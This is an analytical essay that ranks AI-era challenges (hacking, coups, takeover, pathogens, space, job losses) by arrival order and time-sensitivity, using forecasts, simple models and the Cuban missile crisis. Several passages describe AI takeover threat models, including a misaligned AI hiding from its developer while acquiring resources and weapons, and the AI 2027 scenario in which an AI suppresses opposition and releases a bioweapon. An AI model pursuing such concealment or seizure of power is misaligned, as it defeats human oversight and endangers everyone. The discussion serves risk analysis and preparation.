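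Societies could miss out on abundance if established industries persuaded governments to block competition from AI, or if most of the people who would benefit had not been born and so had no say. They could also produce great wealth and share it badly. Suppose average income rose 2.7-fold while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 10%. Total wages would then change by a factor of:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 2.7}{0.60} = 0.45$$

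People who lived only on wages would be 55% poorer on average, even though average income had nearly tripled. Replacing their lost income would take about 12% of the new total income, which is less than most rich countries already spend on pensions and other social programmes. Governments could afford this, but workers would have more leverage to demand it before wages fell, when employers still needed them.

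## Estimating which challenges arrive first

Workers can bargain over AI's profits only while employers still need them, so it matters when that will change and what else will be happening then. Forecasters disagree by years about when each challenge will become pressing, meaning that it could cause serious harm or force a decision that is hard to reverse. The order in which challenges will arrive is easier to estimate, because some depend only on better software while others need laboratories, factories or new laws. Bee-sized drones, for example, become a pressing challenge when a factory is making millions of them, not when a laboratory has built one.

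### What would still take time

One way to estimate which challenges arrive first is to ask what would still take time if a million expert researchers appeared in a data centre tomorrow. They could search for software flaws immediately, because the work needs only thought and computers. To make a new pathogen, someone would still have to grow it and find out whether it spreads. A drone army would need factories. Even if software diagnosed patients better than a hospital's doctors do, regulators, insurers and patients could take years to accept it.

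Most challenges involve several of these limits. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If thinking becomes ten times as fast, a project in which thinking takes 90% of the time will go 5.3 times as fast. If thinking takes only 20% of the time, the project will go just 1.2 times as fast, and even instant thinking would not raise this above 1.25. Challenges that need only thought should therefore arrive first, and those that need heavy industry last.

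The formula assumes that experiments take as long as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to shorten this time too, by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations and running others in parallel. This would bring engineered pathogens forward more than drone armies, because the drones still have to be built.

Law and custom are the hardest limits to put a date on. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people adopt new technology decades after its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. It also asks how regulators could make testing faster, so it does not treat the delay as fixed. A government at war might drop its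 rules within weeks, and military uses of AI could then arrive long before civilian uses of the same technology.

### Software, chips and factories

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops that help in estimating which challenges will arrive first. AI could improve the software used to build AI, design better chips, or help produce more chips. An intelligence explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three (a "full-stack" explosion).

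Software can improve fastest because it needs no new chips. A new chip design has to be manufactured, and making many more chips requires new factories and power stations. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, these usually take one to three years to build, excluding permit delays, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. The software stage would therefore mainly bring forward hacking, persuasion and AI research. Drone armies, much larger nuclear arsenals and industry in space need mines, power stations and robots, so they would probably arrive during or after the growth in chip production.

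The stages also differ in who gains power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. If they are right, the danger of a small group seizing power may be greatest early on, when one company could be far ahead with little outward sign.

The software stage could also be fairly modest. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives Davidson's March 2025 estimate that it would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. At the most likely rate, two software challenges that would otherwise come three years apart would come one year apart. In practice the stages will overlap, since people are already building chip factories without waiting for AI to do it.

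### When one challenge brings another closer

Some challenges make others possible or easier. For example, the forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, which concerns an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, argues that such skills will spread to other companies and eventually to freely available models, so that a plot to disrupt a country's politics would need fewer people. A small group could attack important computer systems at the right moment without having overwhelming force, so better hacking would make coups possible sooner.

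MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone. A president who wants to become a dictator already has an army, legal authority and supporters, so AI would only have to replace the people who refuse to help. A misaligned AI would start with none of these, and would have to gain money, computers and weapons while hiding from the company that built it. The president could therefore succeed with less capable AI.

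This is a good argument if the AI acts alone, but it could instead persuade officials to give it control of the same army. The argument also leaves open how much less capable the president's AI could be. In their work on coups, Davidson and colleagues consider AI that would already outperform top human experts, which may be close to the level an AI would need to take over. If a misaligned AI used the coup for its own ends, the two dangers would arrive together.

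Even if a coup became possible before a takeover, the gap between them might be short. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace of progress, AI good enough for a coup would arrive a year before AI good enough for a takeover. Compressing three years of progress into one would shrink that gap to four months, and compressing ten years into one would shrink it to about five weeks, which is too short to pass a law in most countries.

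### Sequences that others have published

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that damaged public reasoning, concentrated power, highly destructive technologies and AI takeover could all become pressing before superintelligence can help with them. They expect that nanotechnology (including atomically precise manufacturing) and technology for reshaping human preferences will come late in a technology explosion.

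*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed sequence, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In its scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, the US government deploys the AI widely, and the AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to prevent serious opposition. The country then builds robots very quickly. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and launches probes to settle space. The deaths come by mid-2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

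The order of events in a story can differ from the order in which technologies become available. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots can replace people before it uses its biological weapon, so the date of the attack is little evidence of when such a weapon could first exist. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary by an *AI 2027* co-author, expects AI to master hacking before biological weapons. Governments would then have to face hard security questions early, and might have some rules in place before AI mastered the more dangerous skill. The commentary leaves open whether a terrorist could succeed sooner through luck and help from a weaker model.

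The forecast dates have moved repeatedly. When the scenario came out, its authors' single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, shows that those it tracked switched to later dates for superhuman coding during 2025, and that two of them returned to earlier dates in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

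In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained one simple way to estimate this date. They start with *u*, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a regular interval *T*. The time left is:

$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{u_{\text{target}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the target would be reached in about 21 months, or roughly May 2028. But people disagree about the present speed-up. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year.

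After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

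In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which METR's findings do not address. AI could become superhuman at AI research while still being unable to plan a war or run a laboratory, in which case the challenges would arrive further apart.

Other forecasters are also divided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had also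 underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but mainly for AI's capabilities, because its effects on society also depend on how people use it.

The record of *AI 2027* suggests the same distinction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and the August update raised this to 70–90%. The prediction that AI would automate much coding in early 2026 held up well. Two of the clearer misses were about politics and public opinion. China had not merged its AI projects, and the survey used to measure public concern about AI showed no increase. Later updates concentrate on coding and AI research, so they hardly test the scenario's predictions about robots, weapons and space.

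### What had arrived by December 2026

The early part of the expected order has largely held. AI has solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and it speeds up programming and finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. No one has yet built a large industry in space or a machine that can make almost anything molecule by molecule. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in March 2025 that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than fields that need slow experiments. The progress so far is some evidence for their method, but not very strong evidence, because AI was already good at coding when they made the prediction.

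In the fields that moved first, answers are also easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a hacker soon finds out whether an attack works. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In TasteVal, AI chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which is a reason to doubt that the gap is growing everywhere. But each of TasteVal's research problems had a measurable result.

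AI progress in philosophy and political strategy would help distinguish between the two explanations, because these fields need little equipment but offer no quick way to check an answer. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI will improve at them more slowly than at mathematics. Slow feedback could also make helpful abilities arrive later than harmful ones. A developer can measure within minutes whether a chatbot has changed someone's mind, but may wait years to learn whether its advice on a treaty was wise.

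The table lists the challenges in the order they are likely to arrive. The last column shows how confident we can be, given the evidence, about each challenge's position in that order, which is different from confidence that it will happen at all.

| Challenge | Main limit | Earliest clear sign | State in December 2026 | Confidence in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Thought that is easy to check | Rapid rise in newly found flaws | Pressing, but damage is hard to measure | High |
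| Responsibility for AI agents | Law | Agents cause harm and nobody clearly has to pay | Incidents have begun and rules are unsettled | High |
| Persuasion and distrust | Thought, and people's willingness to listen | Chatbots change opinions in experiments | Ability is clear, effect on elections is not | Medium |
| Job losses | Employers' habits and AI's reliability | Less hiring in exposed occupations | Some young workers affected, no mass losses | Medium |
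| Seizure of power by people | Capable AI that obeys a small group | Leaders gain sole control of important AI systems | Disputes over military AI, no known AI-enabled coup | Medium |
| AI takeover | Skill at open-ended tasks | AI does most AI research without people | AI speeds up research, but people still direct it | Low |
| Engineered pathogens | Laboratory work | AI helps beginners succeed at laboratory tasks | Experts disagree about the danger | Low |
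| Digital minds | Understanding of consciousness, and law | Large groups demand rights for AI | First laws and company policies, moral status unknown | Low |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions' dependence on people | AI makes most major company decisions | Institutions still need people | Low |
| Lasting entrenchment of values | Loyal AI throughout a state | AI replaces most officials and police | Not yet possible | Medium |
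| Vast drone armies and nuclear arsenals | Factories | Robots build most of a new factory | No industrial explosion | Medium |
| Competition for space resources | Rockets and factories | Cheap, reusable heavy rockets | Data centres licensed, no large-scale mining | High |
| Nanotechnology and preference-shaping | Long series of experiments | A working general-purpose device | Largely theoretical | Medium |
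| Settlement of other stars | Huge solar industry in space | Machines that copy themselves on bare rock | Theoretical | High |

The timing of engineered pathogens is the hardest to estimate. They should arrive later than cyberattacks because they require laboratory work, but a single skilled group could cause a catastrophe before the technology becomes common. The arrival of digital minds is also hard to estimate because scientists may never agree on when the first one arrived, though people have already started arguing about how to treat AI that seems conscious.

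### What could change the order

If AI progress slows, the challenges that need only today's AI will keep arriving. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, describes a scenario in which companies need years to customise AI, check its security and train staff, while investors stop funding ever-larger projects. Job losses would come gradually, and coups that depend on AI much better than human experts would come later. Space industry could then arrive before some challenges that the table places ahead of it, because rockets can get cheaper without superintelligence. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects AI's effects to follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless something like self-improving AI breaks it. He also argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

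Fast progress in robotics would have the opposite effect on challenges that need factories. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person, so they needed to become far more skilful as well as cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, 100,000 times as much production would mean about 16.6 doublings, and the price would fall to:

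$$0.8^{16.6} \approx 2.5\%$$

A $100,000 robot would then cost about $2,500. Manual workers could lose their jobs soon after office workers, and a coup leader could replace soldiers with robots much earlier. Drone armies would also arrive earlier, but interstellar settlement would probably still come last.

Governments could delay some challenges and bring others forward. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States brings in outside oversight and combines its leading AI projects. This might delay an AI takeover but bring forward a seizure of power by whoever controlled the combined project. A ban on training more capable models would leave existing ones in use, so hacking, persuasion and job losses would continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a country without limits on new factories could soon have most of the world's industry, so such limits would work only if most industrial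 countries adopted them.

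## Ranking challenges by how time-sensitive they are

Time-sensitivity, meaning how much people lose by acting later instead of now, is a better measure of a challenge's urgency than its arrival date. It depends on the window of opportunity, the period in which action can still change the outcome, which can close long before the challenge arrives. Settling other stars will probably be the last of these challenges to arrive, but a ban may be easiest to agree on now, while nobody is close to launching a probe. Job losses have already begun, yet a government that took two years to design a new benefit might lose little by the delay.

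### The case for leaving problems to better AI

Deferring a challenge until more capable, trustworthy AI can help with it is often the right choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster, extra spending on searching by hand helps only until that AI arrives.

People who put alignment first apply this reasoning to almost everything, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to make other preparation useless and an aligned one to make it unnecessary. They can also point out that a takeover can't be undone, unlike a bad law on digital minds, which governments can repeal.

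Karnofsky also puts misaligned AI first, for more modest reasons. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he argues that misalignment is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it, that those steps are difficult, and that the odds improve as more people understand the risk. He thinks people underrate this risk compared with the simpler hope that the right country or company will build powerful AI first. He also has doubts about trying to help the right side win, because people tend to overrate leaders who resemble themselves, and because urging US politicians to compete could lead to a careless national project that other governments rush to match. He still thinks a huge range of other risks gets too little attention, and doesn't claim that they can all wait.

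More pessimistic critics point out that nobody has shown that aligning superintelligence is possible, even in principle. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% may conclude that the only useful work is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. This position is consistent, but it also rules out deferral, because there would be no trustworthy superintelligence to help later. And a lasting ban would still leave people to deal with the problems that weaker AI causes.

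Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, offers a way to compare the two kinds of work. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* the value of the future if people avoid it. The expected value is *pV*, and small improvements change it by about:

$$\Delta(pV) \approx V\,\Delta p + p\,\Delta V$$

Suppose *V*, the value of the future if there is no takeover, is 0.5 on a scale where the best possible future scores 1. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point then adds 0.005 to the expected value of the future. If the risk is 90%, other work must raise *V* by 0.05 to do as much good. If it is 10%, a rise of less than 0.006 is enough. Someone who puts the risk at 90% should therefore require about nine times as much improvement in *V* from other work as someone who puts it at 10%. Some cheap and neglected projects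 could still meet that requirement.

### Problems that may not wait

Deferral fails if a challenge arrives before AI can help with it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. This argument is convincing for coups but weaker for other challenges, because less advanced AI may help with some of them years before superintelligence arrives. AI that finds software flaws can also help repair them, and chatbots that spread conspiracy theories can also argue people out of them.

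Early decisions can also set precedents. Countries are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. But it may have lasted because no country could mine an asteroid, so nobody had much to gain by breaking it. Such a rule could still collapse once a country could get rich by breaking it.

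Other work will take a long time no matter how capable AI becomes. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken their jobs long before. They will also rely heavily on what they already know. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want more responsible people in these positions early, but such people are hard to identify. Karnofsky has seen rival companies each say they are helping the world by trying to beat the other. He suggests trusting those willing to give up some of their lead to be more cautious. However, slow work only has to start early enough to finish in time. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and nobody will need it for thirty, there is little reason to start today.

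Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it built superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather be certain of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of controlling everything. The two options give the same share on average, so this holds only if the first 20% is worth more to the country than each later 20%. One simple way to represent such a preference is to value a share at its square root:

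$$\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45 \quad \text{compared with} \quad 0.2 \times \sqrt{1} = 0.2$$

A government that mainly wants security and prosperity might think this way, while one that wants its ideology to rule everywhere might not. Unequal odds need not prevent a deal, because the stronger side could receive a larger share. Enforcement is a more serious problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share power, so the promise would have to bind a country strong enough to break it. They hope AI can help make such promises credible, but it may not be able to until the winner is already known. The argument shows that waiting could destroy the chance of a deal, but it doesn't show that a reliable deal is available now.

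Deferring a challenge until AI can help still takes preparation, because leaders must be able and willing to use that help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data to train AI for particular problems, changing purchasing and privacy rules that stop officials from using it, and setting standards for AI advisers so that they don't simply flatter leaders. Officials already choose many of their advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, and might ignore a superintelligent adviser that disagreed with them.

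### How likely waiting is to succeed

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose a window of opportunity closes at a rate of *c* per year, useful AI help arrives at a rate of *h* per year, and people then need *L* years to act. If the two events are independent and their yearly rates stay constant, deferral succeeds with probability:

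$$P = e^{-cL}\,\frac{h}{h+c}$$

The fraction is the chance that help arrives before the window closes. The exponential term is the chance that the window then stays open long enough for people to finish the work.

Suppose help takes five years to arrive on average, so *h* is 0.2, and people then need two years to act. Deferral succeeds with a probability of about 0.19 if the window stays open for an average of three years, and about 0.66 if the average is 15 years.

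In this model, cutting a year from the time institutions need to act always raises the chance of success more than getting AI help a year sooner. With the three-year window, cutting a year from the time needed to act raises the chance from 0.19 to 0.27, while getting help a year sooner raises it to 0.22.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because faster AI progress brings both dates forward. Suppose everything that depends on AI happens ten times as fast. Help then arrives after six months on average, and the 15-year window closes after 18 months. Help is still as likely to arrive before the window closes, but if people still need two years to act, the chance of success falls from 0.66 to 0.20, making this window almost as risky as the three-year one.

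Forethought's note gives two reasons why an early intelligence explosion would probably also be a fast one. The feedback loops that AI can automate soonest are also the quickest, and if improvements to AI are hard to find, the explosion will both start later and move more slowly. An early explosion would therefore probably leave people less time both to prepare for it and to react once it begins.

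For some challenges the order of events is nearly fixed, which makes the formula wrong in a different way. Nobody can settle distant galaxies before an enormous space industry exists, so capable AI will almost certainly be available first, and deferral is safer than the formula implies. If persuasive AI always arrived a year before AI that could help govern it, deferral would fail every time. Election dates don't depend on AI progress, so faster progress makes AI help more likely to arrive before a given vote. Estimating the gap between a challenge and the arrival of AI help directly is therefore better than guessing each date separately.

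Slowing AI down would allow more time to address many challenges at once. At half the speed, the chance of success with the three-year window rises from 0.19 to 0.27. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that most leaders would want to slow a very fast explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their positions. But each country would be tempted to cheat, and limits on software would be hard to enforce.

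### Whether donors should save their money

Philanthropists preparing for an intelligence explosion have a similar choice between acting now and waiting. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* describes a conversation between MacAskill and Davidson, released on 30 July 2026. They argue that large donors who take advanced AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it, and should spend most of it during the explosion, when AI workers could do jobs that charities now struggle to fill. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving on a huge scale may require practical lessons that people must learn one at a time, however much AI they have.

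Replying for the funding organisation Manifund, Carol N (2026) says in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that MacAskill's unpublished draft suggested a large donor might give 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund favours 30–50%. Its main argument is that many other future donors also own shares in AI companies. A $1 billion gift might be half of all such funding in 2026. If everyone's investments grew tenfold, the same donor could later give $10 billion, but this might be only 1% of the total.

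That comparison settles the question only if a donor's influence depends on their share of the total. If AI let donors buy far more useful work with the same money, someone funding 1% of a huge effort could achieve more than someone funding half of a small one. Manifund's argument about experience is stronger. New organisations need time to discover what works and earn trust, and donors who give early can learn from the results. MacAskill agrees that the best use of money now may be spending that makes later giving more effective, so the two sides disagree partly about how much current spending has that effect.

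Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on the reply, rejects saving. He expects that by the time donors spent the money, humanity would either have lost or have plenty of funding. Carol N suggests a deeper reason for the disagreement. MacAskill thinks choosing well among futures in which humanity survives matters more than preventing extinction, because those futures differ so much in value. Someone who thinks survival is the main problem has much less reason to save.

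The case for saving also depends on very high returns. Multiplying money tenfold in five years requires a return of about 58% a year. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes 5% after inflation. A commenter thinks 50–100% is reasonable for funds that specialise in AI, but Dickens replies that shares with unusually high returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

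Dickens's model ignores investment returns and spreads donations evenly over the time remaining. A donor who thinks a singularity is equally likely in five or ten years would donate 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for another five. With a median of seven years, the recommended starting rate is about 20% a year. In an earlier model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate was only 5% a year for a ten-year timeline. These models are too simple to settle how fast to donate, but they show how a donor can plan for more than one possible date.

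Some donors are already giving faster. The couple in *Donating 80% while it still counts* had given half since 2014, then drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. *We need unhobbled donors* urges others to give early too, before a wave of new money arrives. The best candidates for early spending are projects that can't be sped up. A commenter on Manifund's reply mentions growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, which should be ready before the risk of war or a pandemic rises.

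### An order of urgency

MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the challenges on their list by whether they can be deferred until superintelligence can help. They expect some, such as AI takeover and new weapons, to arrive before then. They also think the chance to act on concentrated power, competitive pressures, value lock-in, digital minds and space may end early. They would leave only nanotechnology and preference-shaping technology mostly until later, while a few people develop expertise in them. This sorting is a useful argument against deferring everything, but it marks so many challenges as urgent that it gives little help in choosing between them.

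A full ranking also has to consider stakes and tractability, meaning how much difference people can make by working on a problem now. Suppose an attempt today has a 10% chance of success, and a later attempt with AI help has a 50% chance if it comes in time. With the three-year window, the later attempt succeeds a little under 10% of the time (0.19 × 50%), so someone who can make only one attempt has little reason to prefer either. With the 15-year window, waiting succeeds about 33% of the time and is the better choice. If people can make both attempts, trying now adds about 9 percentage points to the overall chance of success in the first case and 7 in the second, provided that an early failure doesn't spoil the later attempt. Multiplying these gains by the stakes gives a rough measure of urgency.

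The table starts with the challenges where delay would probably do the most harm. The ratings are judgements about which parts of each challenge need work now and which could wait.

| Challenge | Work needed now | Work that could wait | Stakes | Tractability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by people | Limits on who controls military AI | Wider constitutional reform | Very high | Medium |
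| AI takeover | Alignment research and outside testing | Aligning much more capable systems | Very high | Medium |
| Engineered pathogens | Protective equipment and DNA screening | New treatments | Very high | High |
| Lasting entrenchment of values | Expiry dates in new treaties | Choosing permanent institutions | Very high | Medium |
| Persuasion and distrust | Independent tests of chatbots' honesty | AI advice on ethical disputes | High | Medium |
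| Gradual disempowerment | Tracking AI's role and widening ownership | Deciding the long-term role of human work | Very high | Low |
| Vast drone armies and nuclear arsenals | Norms on autonomous weapons | Better methods of inspection | High | Low |
| Digital minds | Research and cheap precautions | Rights to vote and own property | Uncertain, possibly very high | Low |
| Space | A ban on settlement probes | Dividing up distant resources | Uncertain, possibly very high | Low |
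| Cyberattacks | Repairing known flaws | Rewriting old software | Medium | High |
| Responsibility for AI agents | A rule on who compensates victims first | Detailed technical standards | Low | High |
| Job losses | Help for young workers | A new benefits system | Medium | Medium |
| Nanotechnology and preference-shaping | A few experts to watch progress | Almost everything else | High | Low |

Cyberattacks arrive first but rank low because people can usually repair the damage, and AI can already help. They would rank higher if an attack could disable a country's defences or make a coup possible. Engineered pathogens rank high partly because equipment bought now would help against many diseases. For anyone who thinks takeover is very likely, it ranks first and the other entries count for much less.

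According to Forethought, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration as its second most important problem. This is only weak support for putting seizures of power near the top, because 80,000 Hours told Forethought that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the ranking. On tractability, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists specific work people could start, beginning with an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems. Such tests could help with both seizures of power and persuasion, which is a reason to run them early.

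The ranking would also change with the date of the explosion. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* suggests asking when people will make the most important decisions, and treating the answer as a distribution instead of a deadline. It uses estimates, endorsed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that place 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then gives triple weight to work done before 2029 and one-third weight to work done after 2036, because early work is more neglected and easier to target. This raises the share before 2029 to 44% and lowers the share after 2036 to 13%.

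Those weights are little more than guesses, and they determine the answer. Reversing them would put only 3% of the importance before 2029 and 71% after 2036. There is some case for doing so for many of these challenges. Forethought finds that work against takeover probably does the most good if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years, but that other work to improve the future does the most good if full automation is more than ten years away. A commenter on *Broad timelines* replies that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI arrives early. That is a good reason to begin with measures such as protective equipment, which are worth having whether AI arrives early or late.

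### Acting too early and too late

Treating a challenge's early arrival date, or someone's forecast, as a deadline can make the challenge seem more urgent than it is. Karnofsky considers whether governments should create a universal basic income before AI causes mass unemployment, but isn't convinced that this would be easier now. Voters might be more willing to support it once many people are out of work, although workers would have less bargaining power. The 2027 UN conference that might produce new space agreements is also an uncertain deadline, because it may not take place. Before calling a challenge urgent, whoever ranks it should be able to name what people could no longer do if they waited a year.

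Urgency can lead to premature rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computing. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit of 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates suit decisions where people expect to learn more, such as how to divide resources in space. They are more dangerous for limits on power, because a leader who had become powerful enough could refuse to renew those limits.

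Intelsat also shows why it is risky to leave institutions until last. Talks on its permanent agreements began after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. At ten times the usual pace of technological progress, those nine years would bring ninety years' worth of change. If progress is gradual, the start of an intelligence explosion may be hard to notice, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark it, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. But people may disagree about whether AI has reached that point, and by the time they are sure, it may be too late to start hiring staff and passing laws. Governments could set up an institution beforehand, train its staff, and give it legal powers that take effect only at the agreed point.

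## Checking the list against what decision-makers can handle at once

Even if new institutions were ready in advance, presidents, prime ministers and their closest advisers would have to make the largest decisions themselves, and they can give proper attention to only a few at a time. Decision-maker bandwidth is the number of serious problems that leaders and institutions can handle well at once. A ranking of ten urgent problems is of little use to a leader with time for three, unless it also shows which ones other people can handle and which ones make the rest worse.

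### Why leaders take big issues in turn

Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how organisations make decisions, argued that people can think hard about only one or a few things at once. Organisations partly escape this limit by dividing up the work. A health ministry can plan for epidemics while a finance ministry writes the budget. But some issues are too expensive, controversial or broad for a single ministry, so they go up to a president or cabinet, who deal with them mostly one at a time. *Bounded rationality and policy agendas* (2014) calls this a "bottleneck" and adds that problems can go unattended for long periods.

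In *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), a memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy describes the US secretary of state's position as at least five full-time jobs. About a dozen crises of varying importance came up every week, along with "one or two major crises" that never seemed to go away, so the secretary could not follow them all in detail.

Giving decision-makers more information does not increase how much they can handle at once. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) follows Simon in treating attention as the scarce resource, because lobbyists, think tanks and government agencies already supply more information than legislators can use. For example, policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until news outlets published photographs of the abuse.

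Jones and Baumgartner look for signs of limited attention in government budgets. If officials adjusted each programme a little every year, spending *P* in year *t* would be:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here *e* is the combined effect of many separate influences, so the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. But US budgets from 1947 to 2003 contain more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would, and fewer in between. We would expect this if leaders ignored most programmes for years and then suddenly noticed one. Other researchers found similar patterns in Britain, Germany, Danish local government and Texas school districts.

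This evidence is indirect, since laws that make change difficult can also hold spending steady until pressure builds up. Budgets also can't show how many issues a president can handle at once, so "three" is only an example. But even a generous limit causes trouble if decisions arrive faster than they can be settled. Suppose a cabinet can work on three major decisions at a time and each takes four months. It can settle nine a year, which is plenty if six arrive. If arrivals double to 12, it falls behind by three a year, and if they grow tenfold to 60, by 51. Halving the time each decision takes would let it keep up with 12 a year, but with 60 it would still fall behind by 42.

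### The missile crisis in 31 hours

Leaders may also have less time for each decision. The table shows how compressing the Cuban missile crisis tenfold would have affected two important parts of it.

| Period | Length in 1962 | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |
| Secret discussions before President Kennedy's public speech | Just over 6 days | About 15 hours |
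| From Robert Kennedy's last appeal to the Soviet ambassador until news that the missiles would go | About 14 hours | About 85 minutes |

In another example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

Robert Kennedy considered the secret discussions essential. He thought that deciding within 24 hours would have brought "far greater risks" (MacAskill and Moorhouse misquote this as "far more risks"). If events had moved ten times as fast, the group would have had less than 24 hours to decide.

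Robert Kennedy was describing a success he had helped bring about. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to this memoir, which is a good reason to be careful with what he wrote about himself. His point about haste is more believable, because dangerous options were always available. Even after the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles, one senior military adviser suggested attacking the next day. But Kennedy also wrote that leaders have time to think in most great crises.

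A technology explosion would not shorten every crisis tenfold, because diplomats would still talk at the same speed. In 1962, much of the time pressure came from construction at the missile bases. If construction had gone ten times as fast, Kennedy would have had far less time before the missiles were ready. A dispute over an election result might not speed up at all. The compressed crisis is therefore a better guide to dangers that AI accelerates, such as cyberattacks and weapons programmes, than to politics in general.

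### When one emergency displaces work on another

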